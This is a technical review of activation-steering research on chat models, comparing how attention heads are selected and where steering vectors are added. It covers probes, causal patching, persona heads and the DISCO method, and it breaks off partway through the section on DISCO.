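Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make LLaMA-7B and two chat models derived from it, Alpaca and Vicuna, more truthful. They used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA and paired each one with its true and false reference answers, which gave 5,918 examples. The model reads a question together with an answer, and the researchers record the output $o^{(j)}$ of every head $j$ at the last token. For each head they train a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from this output alone whether the answer was true:

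$$p_j=\mathrm{sigmoid}(w_j\cdot o^{(j)})$$

For many heads the probe did no better than chance on examples it had not seen. The best head, in layer 14, reached 83.3%.

The researchers then rank the heads by probe accuracy and steer the top $K$ at every token of the answer:

$$o^{(j)}\leftarrow o^{(j)}+\alpha\,\sigma_j\,\theta_j$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the direction of the difference between the head's mean outputs for true and false answers, and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction. A strength of 15 moves a head's output by 15 standard deviations. After trying various combinations on LLaMA-7B, the researchers settled on 48 heads and a strength of 15.

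A model could score perfectly on truthfulness by answering "I have no comment" to everything, so the main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. Steering raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% in Vicuna. The score rose with steering strength up to a point, then fell because the model answered "I have no comment" more often.

Li and colleagues also measured how well the steered models predicted ordinary web text. Alpaca's loss rose from 2.56 to 2.92, which raises perplexity by about 43%, and Vicuna's rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which roughly doubles perplexity. A doubling is hard to call a relatively low increase, as they do. Steering raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on MMLU from 35.7% to 40.2%, perhaps because MMLU's questions resemble those used to find the directions.

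Steering selected heads raised the score more than steering all of them. In LLaMA-7B, the score was 30.5% without steering, 35.4% with all heads steered and 42.3% with only the selected heads steered, using the best strength for each method. This supports selecting heads, although steering the selected heads also shifted the model's predictions on web text more than three times as far as steering all heads did.

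### Why a probe can pick the wrong heads

A probe can find information about truth in a head's output whether or not later layers use it when the model writes an answer. The probe also reads the head after the answer has ended, so the head's output could indicate that a statement was false even if the head did not help write it.

In LLaMA-7B, probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate at recognising true answers than the model was at producing them. Li and colleagues thought steering might bring the information the probes detected into the model's answers. But the gap also weakens their rule for selecting heads, because if the model often fails to use this information, finding it in a head is weak evidence that the head affects the answer.

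Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the rule on Alpaca-7B by steering the 16 heads with the highest probe accuracy and, for comparison, 16 random sets of 16 heads. With the mean-difference vectors of Inference-Time Intervention, steering the heads chosen by probe accuracy worked clearly better, and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect.

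Wang and Veitch then replaced the mean differences with trained edits. They optimised each edit to make true answers more likely than false ones, and restricted it to the chosen heads. The random sets of heads now often did as well as the probe's choices, and both came close to the results of the same training with no restriction on heads. The researchers also trained edits for 24 random heads, one head at a time. Five of these heads matched the unrestricted training, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

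These results suggest that the earlier advantage came from the vectors. When a head's output is nearly the same for true and false answers, the mean difference is mostly noise, so steering along it has little effect. A trained edit does not depend on that difference. It had another advantage here because its strength could vary with the outputs of all heads in the layer, even when it wrote through only one.

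### Generative Causal Mediation

In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) choose attention heads by changing their outputs and measuring the effect on a long answer. The method has five steps.

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one word but lead to different answers. For sycophancy, a user presents a haiku, says "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku", and asks for a critique.
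2. Let the model answer both prompts. It praises the poem that the user loves and criticises the poem that the user hates. The answers are about 128 tokens long.
3. Run the model on the "love" prompt, but replace the output of one head with the output that head had on the "hate" prompt. This is activation patching.
4. Measure how probable the critical answer has become relative to the praising one.
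5. Repeat this for every head and all 50 pairs of prompts, rank the heads by their average effect, and steer the top few per cent together.

If $p$ is the original prompt, $r$ its answer, $r'$ the contrasting answer and $z'$ the head's output on the contrasting prompt, the score for head output $z$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(z)=\log\pi(r'\mid p,\,z\leftarrow z')-\log\pi(r\mid p,\,z\leftarrow z')$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to a whole answer. The formula does not subtract the same difference for the model without patching, but that would lower every head's score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

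This ranking can differ from a probe's. In an invented example, a probe predicts the user's opinion with 95% accuracy from head A and 70% from head B. The table gives the log-probabilities of the two answers.

| Head patched | Critical answer | Praising answer | Score | Gain over no patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −150 | −90 | −60 | – |
| A | −149 | −90 | −59 | 1 |
| B | −138 | −94 | −44 | 16 |

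A probe would rank head A first, while activation patching ranks head B first. Patching head B alone still leaves the praising answer far more probable, so the method steers several heads together.

Activation patching needs a separate run for every head. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear estimate, multiplying the gradient of the log-probability difference between the two answers by the change in each head's output. Two forward passes and one backward pass cover all heads for a pair of prompts. A knockout sets a head's output to zero instead of patching it, which shows how much the model relies on that head to produce the difference.

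### Results on refusal, sycophancy and verse

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested three tasks: making a model refuse harmless requests, making it criticise a poem that the user likes, and making it answer in verse. They used the chat models Qwen1.5-14B, OLMo-2 13B and SOLAR-10.7B. As baselines, they selected heads at random or with the probes from Inference-Time Intervention.

For each selection method, the researchers steered 1 to 10%, 50% or 100% of the heads at strengths from 1 to 10, which makes 120 combinations. They applied a separate steering vector at each token position in the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it received the top score for each of intended behaviour, relevance and fluency. The table shows the average success rate over all 120 combinations when they added mean differences to the heads.

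| Model | Task | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Knockouts | Probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Refusal | 46% | 41% | 27% | 20% | 25% |
| Qwen | Sycophancy | 78% | 80% | 79% | 66% | 64% |
| Qwen | Verse | 28% | 30% | 36% | 17% | 17% |
| OLMo | Refusal | 55% | 55% | 41% | 58% | 28% |
| OLMo | Sycophancy | 70% | 69% | 58% | 64% | 53% |
| OLMo | Verse | 34% | 36% | 20% | 12% | 11% |
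| SOLAR | Refusal | 24% | 23% | 20% | 14% | 13% |
| SOLAR | Sycophancy | 79% | 78% | 70% | 71% | 60% |
| SOLAR | Verse | 46% | 46% | 21% | 15% | 13% |

Activation patching beat random selection in all nine rows and beat probes in eight. Attribution patching did about as well with a fraction of the compute. The gap with probes was largest for verse, where heads selected with probes were hardly better than random ones.

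The researchers also tried steering by overwriting a head's output with its scaled average on the contrasting prompts, and by representation fine-tuning, which trains a small edit for each head. The average success rate across all three steering methods was 40% for both activation patching and attribution patching, 34% for probes, 27% for random heads and 26% for knockouts. When the researchers overwrote the outputs, probes clearly beat activation patching in three of the nine cases.

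These averages include many settings that no developer would use, such as steering every head at strength 10, which almost always failed. A high average therefore shows that a selection method works across many settings, but it is weaker evidence of how well the method works at its best setting. The next table gives the best success rates for Qwen, again with mean differences.

| Head selection | Refusal, up to 5% of heads | Refusal, up to 10% | Verse, up to 5% | Verse, up to 10% |
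|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 90% | 90% | 80% | 82% |
| Attribution patching | 80% | 94% | 80% | 80% |
| Knockouts | 30% | 92% | 74% | 96% |
| Probes | 56% | 58% | 36% | 44% |
| Random heads | 68% | 94% | 20% | 98% |

With at most 5% of the heads, patching was clearly better than random selection. With up to 10%, random selection matched patching on refusal and did better on verse. Its 98% on verse came from one lucky draw of 6% of the heads, and the draws of 4% and 5% failed completely at the same strength. For sycophancy, every method reached 100% with 5% of the heads or fewer. So causal ranking makes a small set of heads much more reliable, but a developer who can test several random sets may find one that works as well.

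All these figures are probably too optimistic, because the researchers used the same 50 prompts to choose the heads, compute the vectors and find the best settings. Their significance tests are also weaker than they look, because the researchers treat 3,240 combinations of model, task and settings as separate comparisons, although neighbouring settings share most of their heads and all of their prompts.

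### Transfer and side effects

On new prompts, the success rate was 40–80% for refusal, 20–80% for verse and 10–30% for sycophancy, depending on the model. The new sycophancy prompts, in which experts share an opinion about language technology, were very different from requests to critique a haiku. Steering by token position may have made the transfer harder, since a vector computed for the word "love" in one prompt can be applied to an unrelated word in another.

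A deeper problem with the sycophancy task is that both answers agree with the user. In the contrasting prompt, the model criticises the haiku because the user says they hate it. Steering from one answer towards the other may simply make the model act as if the user disliked the poem, which would produce more criticism without making the model less inclined to agree with people. A developer who wants honest feedback would need one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees, with the user's opinion the same in both prompts.

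An answer counts as a success only if it is relevant and fluent, so badly damaged answers count as failures. The success rates do not separate these from coherent answers that lacked the intended behaviour, so they cannot replace a trade-off curve.

The variants that found the smallest effective sets of heads tended to cause the largest losses on MMLU, even though accuracy also fell as the researchers raised the strength or steered more heads. Steering all heads at strength 1 hardly lowered MMLU accuracy and worked well on the prompts used for the search, reaching 94% on refusal, 100% on sycophancy and 94% on verse in Qwen. A small set of heads usually needs a much higher strength to work as well, which may explain the greater damage.

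Steering all heads works only within a narrow range of strengths, however. At strength 2, Qwen's success rate on refusal dropped from 94% to 6%, and at strength 3 it was zero. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also found that steering all heads sometimes made answers less fluent or less relevant.

This partly conflicts with Inference-Time Intervention, where steering all heads did much worse than steering selected ones. The scaling of the vectors could explain the difference. Li and colleagues push each head by the same number of standard deviations, even if its output barely differs between true and false answers. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues add the raw mean difference, which is small for heads that the prompts barely affect, so irrelevant heads get only a small push even if they aren't excluded. They also found that steering got worse when they scaled all mean-difference vectors to the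 same length, which fits this explanation.

### Does locating a behaviour show where to intervene?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, raised a general objection to this kind of search. They used causal tracing to locate facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" lowered this to 0.001. They then restored the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the probability returned. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

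They next used ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one MLP matrix, and tested whether it worked best at the layers that tracing had identified. For 652 facts, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit at layer 6 was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

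The ease of the edits may partly explain this result. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the finding also held for other measures of success, another dataset and GPT-2 XL. Hase and colleagues then tested variants of the task, including erasing and strengthening facts, with four editing methods, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

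Their explanation is that tracing finds where a fact travels through the model on a normal run, whereas an edit can override that information from elsewhere in the model. They limit the claim to short factual prompts and edits to MLP weights, so it may not apply to attention heads or to behaviours such as flattery.

Generative Causal Mediation only partly answers the objection. Its rankings do predict which small sets of heads respond well to mean-difference steering, which Sankaranarayanan and colleagues present as a stronger result than Hase and colleagues' result. The rankings succeed partly because the measurement closely resembles the intervention. Patching changes a head's output from its value on one prompt to its value on the other, and mean-difference steering adds the average of such changes. Similarly, in Hase and colleagues' factual experiments, tracing predicted editing best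 when they made the editing task resemble tracing, although the link remained weak.

The advantage of causal rankings also shrinks when the steering vector is trained. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared their rankings with the two baselines in 18 cases for each way of steering. At least one causal ranking was significantly better in 94% of the cases with mean differences, but in only 44% with representation fine-tuning. This matches what Wang and Veitch found when they trained edits for random heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues concede that locating a behaviour may not be strictly necessary for controlling it.

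*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical work on explaining neural networks through interventions, describes an extreme case in which an activation has the same value for every input. Patching it from one prompt to another changes nothing, so it ranks last by causal effect. Adding a vector there can still change the model's behaviour, because the vector moves the activation to a value that no prompt produces.

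A mean difference at such a place would be zero, so the developer would have nothing to add. This may explain why the choice of heads matters so much for mean differences and less for trained edits. A mean difference can work only where the two sets of prompts already produce different outputs, and patching favours heads where that difference also affects the answer. Training can find useful directions elsewhere.

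If so, the size of the activation difference should already be a fairly good guide, and some evidence supports this. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) ranks finer units by how consistently their activation changes affect the model's output scores. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, this ranking gave a score of 83.96, compared with 83.12 for a ranking by activation difference and 79.08 for random units. Ranking by activation difference therefore achieved most of the gain over random selection without estimating the effect on the output.

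The developer who wants less sycophancy can reasonably use causal ranking to shortlist heads to steer with a mean-difference vector. The ranking does not show that only those heads would work, or that steering them has the fewest side effects.

### Variation across model families

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested whether a vector could replace the worked examples in a prompt. They used two older steering methods based on activation patching, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were simple, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating single words. A model can usually learn such a task from five worked examples.

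The first method builds a function vector. It ranks heads by how much patching them helps the model give the correct answer, adds up the average outputs of the top heads, and injects the sum into the residual stream at one layer. The second method builds a task vector by copying the whole residual stream at one layer from a prompt with examples, without ranking heads. The table shows how many combinations of model and task recovered a given share of the accuracy reached with five examples.

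| Method | At least 50% recovered | At least 90% recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, after a search over settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, after a search over layers | 69% | 35% |

Function vectors came close to the five-example accuracy in only about half of the cases, even after an extensive search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures, including the number of layers and heads, and found no pattern that explained the failures.

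The number of heads needed also varied. In the original work on function vectors, performance in GPT-J levelled off after about 10 heads. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half the model's heads. Translation into English worked best with few heads, while translation from English needed 64 to 128. Chat models gained more from additional heads than their base models did, which may mean that instruction training spreads a task over more of the network.

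These results do not show that the causal rankings of heads are wrong in the failing models, because a function vector enters the residual stream at a single layer and could fail even with well-chosen heads if that layer is unsuitable. Generative Causal Mediation avoids this problem by steering each head directly, and its tasks are closer to what the developer wants to control. But its three models are similar in size and had the same kind of preference training, so they provide little evidence of how the method's performance varies across model families.

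With mean differences and less than 10% of the heads, the best causal ranking induced refusal in 96% of cases in OLMo and 94% in Qwen, but only 64% in SOLAR. A developer therefore cannot assume that the number of heads or the strength found for one model will suit another. Attribution patching can rank the heads again for each new model with little compute, but the developer still has to generate and check answers at many strengths, which takes most of the effort.

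## Three attention heads that carry persona and style

Izawa and colleagues pick attention heads from the geometry of the activations alone, whereas causal ranking measures how each head affects an answer. They then test their choice by steering and removing the heads. In each of two chat models, the method picks three heads in one layer, out of 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B and 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, which they call Style Modulation Heads. In most of their tests, steering these heads gave more control over a persona than steering the residual stream, at the same coherence.

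### Noise in the residual stream

The method starts from persona vectors, the mean differences between answers under opposing system prompts. The six personas are evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a defeatist who expects every effort to fail. Each vector comes from 20 questions asked under five pairs of system prompts, which gives 200 answers. The test of the steered model uses 20 new questions under the same system prompts.

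They began with the usual site, the residual stream after the MLP. Coherence fell whether they strengthened or suppressed a persona, but it fell sooner and more steeply when they strengthened it. In one test question, a user had missed a project deadline and asked what to tell the team. The system prompt already asked Qwen for the loser persona, and the vector strengthened it. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of single answers, out of 100.

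| Strength | Persona | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

The persona gained less than 7 points over this range, while coherence lost almost 34.

Izawa and colleagues blame the injection site, the residual stream, which holds the sum of everything that earlier layers have written, including knowledge, places, dates and whether a statement is true. A mean difference computed there also picks up differences unrelated to the persona, and a larger steering strength amplifies those too. If the persona enters the stream at one identifiable component, a vector computed from that component's output should contain less of this noise.

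### Finding the layer and the heads

To find the component, the researchers computed each persona vector at the input and output of attention and of the MLP in every layer, then compared the vectors' directions by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions). In the residual stream, the persona direction changes gradually through the early layers, then turns sharply when the attention output of layer 20 in Qwen, or layer 14 in Llama, is added. It barely changes from there to the last layer.

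A sharp turn might only mark a point where the model moves to another stage of processing, whatever the text, so the researchers looked for one in the average activations from 1,000 ordinary questions. In Llama, these showed no sharp turn at the layers where the persona vectors turn. In Qwen, the two patterns looked somewhat alike, though the persona vectors changed much more abruptly. The evidence for a persona-specific layer is therefore stronger in Llama.

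Next they steered each attention output and each MLP output in turn, at a strength of 2.5 and with neutral system prompts. Steering the attention outputs at the turning layers had a large effect, except that layer 19 worked best for hallucination in Qwen. Steering MLP outputs had very little effect at any layer. This step matters because Hase and colleagues had shown that where information is stored can be a poor guide to where an edit works.

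Within the chosen layer, each head $j$ gets a contribution score:

$$s_j=\big(f(o^{(j)})\,W_o^{(j)}\big)\cdot f(a)$$

Here $f$ is the mean difference between answers with and without the persona, $o^{(j)}$ is the head's output, $W_o^{(j)}$ is its slice of the output projection, and $a$ is the output of the whole attention step. The bracketed term is the head's contribution to the persona vector of the attention output. The dot product is large if this contribution is long and points in the same direction as that vector.

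An invented layer with four heads shows how the score works.

| Head | Contribution | Score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 12 | 75% |
| B | (1.5, −0.5) | 6 | 37.5% |
| C | (0.5, −2) | 2 | 12.5% |
| D | (−1, 1.5) | −4 | −25% |
| All heads | (4, 0) | 16 | 100% |

The scores add up to the squared length of the total, because the contributions add up to the total. Head C's contribution is longer than head B's but scores lower, because most of it is at right angles to the total. Head D's contribution points against the total, so its score is negative.

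In the real models, a few heads scored far above the rest. In Qwen, the researchers used heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20 for every persona except hallucination, and heads 8, 9 and 11 of layer 19 for hallucination. In Llama, they used heads 24, 30 and 32 of layer 14 for all six personas. Scoring by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, picked out the same heads. Recomputing the scores is still safer than copying the published head numbers. At least one of the numbers for Llama must be wrong, because the model has 32 heads per layer but its lists include both a head 0 and a head 32.

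Steering each high-scoring head on its own, at a strength of 7.5, raised the persona ratings. Heads with higher scores tended to raise them more, and the most effective head varied by persona.

The score takes little compute because it needs only the activations already recorded for the persona vectors. But it measures agreement with the attention output's mean difference, which may include more than the persona. If the sycophantic answers in the examples were also longer, a head that affects length could score well.

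### Removing the heads

For the ablation, Izawa and colleagues used system prompts to elicit the persona and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero at every token of the prompt and the answer. In Qwen, they started with the heads in layer 20, then also zeroed those in layers 15 and 19. Persona ratings dropped sharply. Ablating high-scoring heads in layers 24 and 18, where steering had done little, hardly changed the ratings. The results in Llama were similar.

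Coherence and MMLU accuracy held steady throughout. In Qwen, instruction following also held steady while the researchers removed the heads in layers 20 and 15. They conclude that the heads are specialised for persona and style and separate from the parts of the model that handle facts and instructions. The drop in persona ratings is good evidence that the model needs these heads to take on a persona. The steady benchmark scores are weaker evidence of specialisation. Removing random heads also left coherence, MMLU and instruction following unchanged, so a model with hundreds of heads can apparently lose a few without much harm.

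Every persona in this experiment came from a system prompt. The heads might generate the persona, or they might carry the instruction "please the user" from the system prompt to the answer. Removing them would lower the ratings in both cases. The difference matters for the developer with the sycophantic model, because that model flatters users without being instructed to. Its sycophancy comes from training and could depend on other components.

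### Comparing five injection sites

The main experiment compares five sites in the same layer: the residual stream after the MLP, the residual stream after attention, the attention output before it joins the stream, the three heads, and the three heads plus one or two heads with negative scores. The researchers included the last because they thought opposing heads might keep the style from becoming excessive and so protect coherence.

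They tested each site in two directions. To amplify a persona, they used neutral system prompts and added the vector. To suppress it, they used system prompts that ask for the persona and subtracted the vector. Strengths ranged from 0.5 to 10 for the larger sites and up to 14 for the heads, since a few heads need a higher strength. The researchers kept raising the strength where the persona ratings had not yet peaked.

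The researchers then give each site an area score, the average of the best persona ratings it can reach while keeping coherence at or above each level from 80 upwards. High ratings don't count if coherence falls below 80. Suppose a site produced three usable results: a persona rating of 20 at coherence 95, 50 at coherence 90 and 70 at coherence 82. With 95 as the upper limit, the best rating is 20 for coherence levels from 90 to 95, 50 from 82 to 90 and 70 from 80 to 82. Weighting each rating by the width of its range gives an average of about 43.

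These are the scores for amplifying a persona:

| Model | Persona | Stream after MLP | Stream after attention | Attention output | Three heads | With opposing heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Evil | 14.3 | 22.3 | 25.8 | 18.2 | 22.8 |
| Qwen | Sycophantic | 22.7 | 40.1 | 33.3 | 49.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen | Hallucinating | 48.2 | 62.7 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 36.5 |
| Qwen | Humorous | 17.8 | 29.6 | 28.9 | 60.7 | 41.1 |
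| Qwen | Loser | 43.1 | 33.7 | 37.6 | 50.7 | 25.3 |
| Qwen | Passionate | 90.3 | 94.3 | 93.0 | 94.8 | 88.0 |
| Llama | Evil | 18.4 | 41.4 | 23.0 | 29.4 | 12.9 |
| Llama | Sycophantic | 28.2 | 31.5 | 22.8 | 31.4 | 15.9 |
| Llama | Hallucinating | 26.4 | 56.3 | 36.3 | 38.5 | 25.9 |
| Llama | Humorous | 25.9 | 42.4 | 22.8 | 66.5 | 40.4 |
| Llama | Loser | 40.4 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 53.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama | Passionate | 87.7 | 92.4 | 79.6 | 94.5 | 55.0 |

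For suppression, a higher score means that less of the persona is left:

| Model | Persona | Stream after MLP | Stream after attention | Attention output | Three heads | With opposing heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Evil | 99.4 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen | Sycophantic | 76.3 | 87.4 | 82.7 | 91.4 | 91.1 |
| Qwen | Hallucinating | 43.7 | 42.8 | 37.3 | 73.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen | Humorous | 70.0 | 97.4 | 89.4 | 100.0 | 90.4 |
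| Qwen | Loser | 97.0 | 98.9 | 97.5 | 99.8 | 88.1 |
| Qwen | Passionate | 65.2 | 80.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 74.0 |
| Llama | Evil | 43.8 | 78.8 | 91.1 | 99.9 | 13.2 |
| Llama | Sycophantic | 33.6 | 65.2 | 58.2 | 91.5 | 71.3 |
| Llama | Hallucinating | 18.7 | 50.5 | 55.8 | 91.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama | Humorous | 40.7 | 94.0 | 89.1 | 100.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama | Loser | 63.6 | 94.1 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 77.7 |
| Llama | Passionate | 48.6 | 76.2 | 57.9 | 81.8 | 58.5 |

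Steering the three heads gave the best score in 11 of the 12 conditions in Qwen, counting one tie, and in 9 of 12 in Llama. One of the largest gains was for the humorous persona in Qwen. Within the usable range of coherence, steering the heads produced an average humour rating of 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the MLP. Adding the opposing heads usually made the results worse.

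The evidence for the heads is clearest for suppression, which is what the developer needs. For sycophancy, the heads score 91.4 in Qwen and 91.5 in Llama. How large their advantage is depends on the alternative. In Llama, the residual stream scores 33.6 after the MLP but 65.2 after attention in the same layer. Averaged over the six personas in Llama, the heads score 94, compared with about 76 for the stream after attention and about 42 after the MLP. Moving from the stream after the MLP to the stream after attention therefore gives about two thirds of the improvement, without choosing any heads.

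Steering the residual stream may also have worked badly in Llama because of the choice of layer. The researchers list one layer per persona for all sites, which they chose by how well attention-output steering worked there. In Llama that is layer 14, but their first experiments followed *Persona Vectors* and steered the residual stream at layer 16. In Qwen the two layers are the same for every persona except hallucination, so this objection does not apply to the humour result.

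### A cleaner vector or a better place?

In Qwen and Llama, intervening on the three heads, the attention output or the stream after attention is arithmetically equivalent. Izawa and colleagues would have got the same answers by adding the three heads' projected vectors directly to the stream.

As in Im and Li's comparison, these three sites differ only in whether the vector comes from every layer so far, all heads in one layer, or just three heads. The comparison fits the hypothesis about noise, but it suggests that the residual stream is a bad place to compute a persona vector, not necessarily a bad place to add one. The support is also indirect, because the experiment measures coherence, not how much of each vector is unrelated to the persona.

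The five sites tested do not include three random heads from the same layer. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that random sets of heads sometimes matched carefully chosen ones, so without that comparison we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from choosing heads by contribution score and how much from using a few heads in a good layer.

### Why MMLU missed the collapse

Steering the residual stream hardly changed MMLU accuracy, except with the hallucinating persona. That exception makes sense, because a vector that makes a model invent facts could well lower its score on a test of facts.

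Besides the shortness of the answers, the timing of the steering probably protects MMLU scores. Izawa and colleagues add the vector only while the model responds, so the model processes the question without steering, and the vector has almost no time to do damage before the answer letter appears. It can cause an error only by making another letter more probable than the correct one, and there is no particular reason for a push towards humour or defeatism to favour B over C. In a long answer, they add the vector at every token, and each odd word becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so a small disturbance can grow into rambling or a loop.

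IFEval requires the model to write more than a single letter, but its score also changed late, probably because a rambling answer can still follow rules such as those about format.

MMLU scores may be more sensitive to steering in other set-ups. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered much larger models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, towards honesty and compassion. Their methods can steer the tokens of the prompt as well as those of the answer. Adding the same vector everywhere lowered scores on MMLU and two tests of open-ended answers more than steering only the tokens that a classifier placed on the wrong side of its boundary. In conversations of several turns, the uniform vector also made the model repeat itself within and between answers, and a test with only one question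 and answer cannot detect repetition between answers. Herbster and colleagues also note that an earlier evaluation of steering covered 17 safety datasets without checking whether the text was coherent.

Perplexity can also mislead by improving as the text gets worse. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of steering as a way to watermark text, steered a small Qwen3 model towards formal language. At a strength of 0.6, the output began to loop, with phrases such as "singular and singularly singular singular". Perplexity was only 1.15 times its normal value, far below the study's cut-off of 10 times for discarding ruined text. Looping text is easy to predict, which keeps its perplexity low. Scoring the text with an unrelated Llama model gave nearly the same ratio, 1.13.

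*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found the same with emotions. Raising the steering strength tenfold in a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model lowered perplexity from 60.5 to 19.6, but the output decayed into repeated words such as "contentment contentment". Other small models instead produced incoherent text with high perplexity, often with words from other languages. Interpreting a change in perplexity therefore requires reading the text itself. Izawa and colleagues found that perplexity in Qwen worsened about equally in both directions, although coherence collapsed much faster when they amplified a persona.

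Multiple-choice questions can also mislead about the target effect. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tested published vectors from Contrastive Activation Addition in two models and found the same mismatch as Panickssery and colleagues. The refusal vector worked only in multiple choice, and the sycophancy vector worked only in free text. A developer who tested the sycophancy vector only with multiple-choice questions would have discarded it, even though it works in free text.

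### How far to trust the coherence score

The alternative, having another model rate coherence, also has problems. Izawa and colleagues asked three people to compare pairs of answers, and the people agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on about 93% of the persona judgements and 92% of the coherence judgements. But the pairs were easy. In the coherence pairs, one answer was rated above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. The area score uses only answers rated 80 or more, and nobody checked whether people can tell an answer rated 82 from one rated 92.

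The judge's instructions also don't fully separate coherence from persona. A perfect coherence score requires an answer without hallucinations, so a model steered to hallucinate loses coherence points when the steering works. The people who compared the answers noticed that incoherent answers from the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas were often in capital letters without line breaks. Some of this could be a very strong expression of the persona.

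The amplification scores depend heavily on how the gaps between tested strengths are treated. The researchers also report a more cautious score, based on the lower edge of each trade-off curve. For the loser persona in Qwen, this lowers the heads' score from 50.7 to 9.5. For sycophancy in Llama, the heads score 23.0 and the stream after attention 17.9, whereas the two were level on the other score. The suppression result is more reliable, because its scores change much less under the cautious version and the heads come first for every persona in both models.

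### Harmful traits and other abilities

The heads did worst when the researchers amplified harmful personas. In Llama, the heads scored 29.4 for evil and 38.5 for hallucination, while the stream after attention scored 41.4 and 56.3. These two results lowered the heads' average amplification score in Llama to about 52, barely above the average for the stream after attention. In Qwen, the heads ranked fourth of the five sites for evil.

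The results for other abilities follow a similar pattern. When the researchers suppressed a persona, steering the heads best preserved MMLU accuracy, perplexity and instruction following. When they amplified harmful personas, steering the residual stream sometimes reduced MMLU accuracy and instruction following less than steering the heads did. In their plot captions, they describe this advantage as applying to amplification in general. Izawa and colleagues suggest that harmful answers involve more than style and draw on parts of the model that also handle facts and instructions. If so, steering three style heads cannot produce them without side effects. MMLU accuracy hardly changes under steering in these models, so differences in it deserve little weight either way.

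The experiments do not support the claim in the paper's lay summary that steering the heads controls the persona while "perfectly preserving" clear and logical writing. Coherence collapses at high strengths with the heads too, and a score of 18.2 for evil in Qwen means that very little of the persona appears before the text degrades. Failing to make a model evil matters little to a developer who wants less sycophancy, but it counts against the idea that these heads control personas in general.

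### Larger models

Izawa and colleagues also searched for such heads in two larger models. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model, the persona direction turned several times instead of once. Steering the attention output strengthened personas in at least six layers between 18 and 28. In layer 24, heads 7 and 8 had high contribution scores, and steering head 2, 7 or 8 raised the persona ratings. Coherence held up even at the strength that maximised the persona, whether they steered whole attention outputs or single heads. Steering only selected heads may therefore do little to protect coherence in this model.

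The other model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its persona direction had no clear turning point. Attention outputs worked best at layer 27, 32 or 39, depending on the persona. Heads 10 and 22 raised the ratings considerably, but the contribution score was no longer a good predictor of which heads would work.

The researchers think that a larger model can spread a function over more layers. They cannot separate the effect of size from that of design, because both larger models also differ in architecture from the two smaller ones. Gemma 3, for instance, normalises the attention output before adding it to the residual stream, which changes each head's contribution.

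For these models, the paper reports searches over layers and heads but does not repeat the five-site comparison. A developer with a larger model would have to steer several layers and test heads one by one, so the method would lose much of its computational advantage over causal ranking.

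## Separate strengths for queries and values

An attention head's output depends on which tokens the head attends to and what it copies from them. Inference-Time Intervention and the persona-head experiments add a vector to the finished output. Torop and colleagues intervene one step earlier with disentangled communication steering (DISCO), which steers the queries and values with a separate strength for each. In most of their tests on two chat models, DISCO shifted behaviour further than steering at seven other sites did under the same limit on incoherent answers.

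### What the vectors do inside a head

Let $s_q$, $s_k$ and $s_v$ be steering vectors for a head's queries, keys and values, with strengths $\alpha_q$, $\alpha_k$ and $\alpha_v$. Each vector is a mean difference, and the developer adds it at every token. A tilde marks a quantity after steering.

Value steering shifts the head's output by the same vector at every token, whatever the prompt contains, because the attention weights sum to one:

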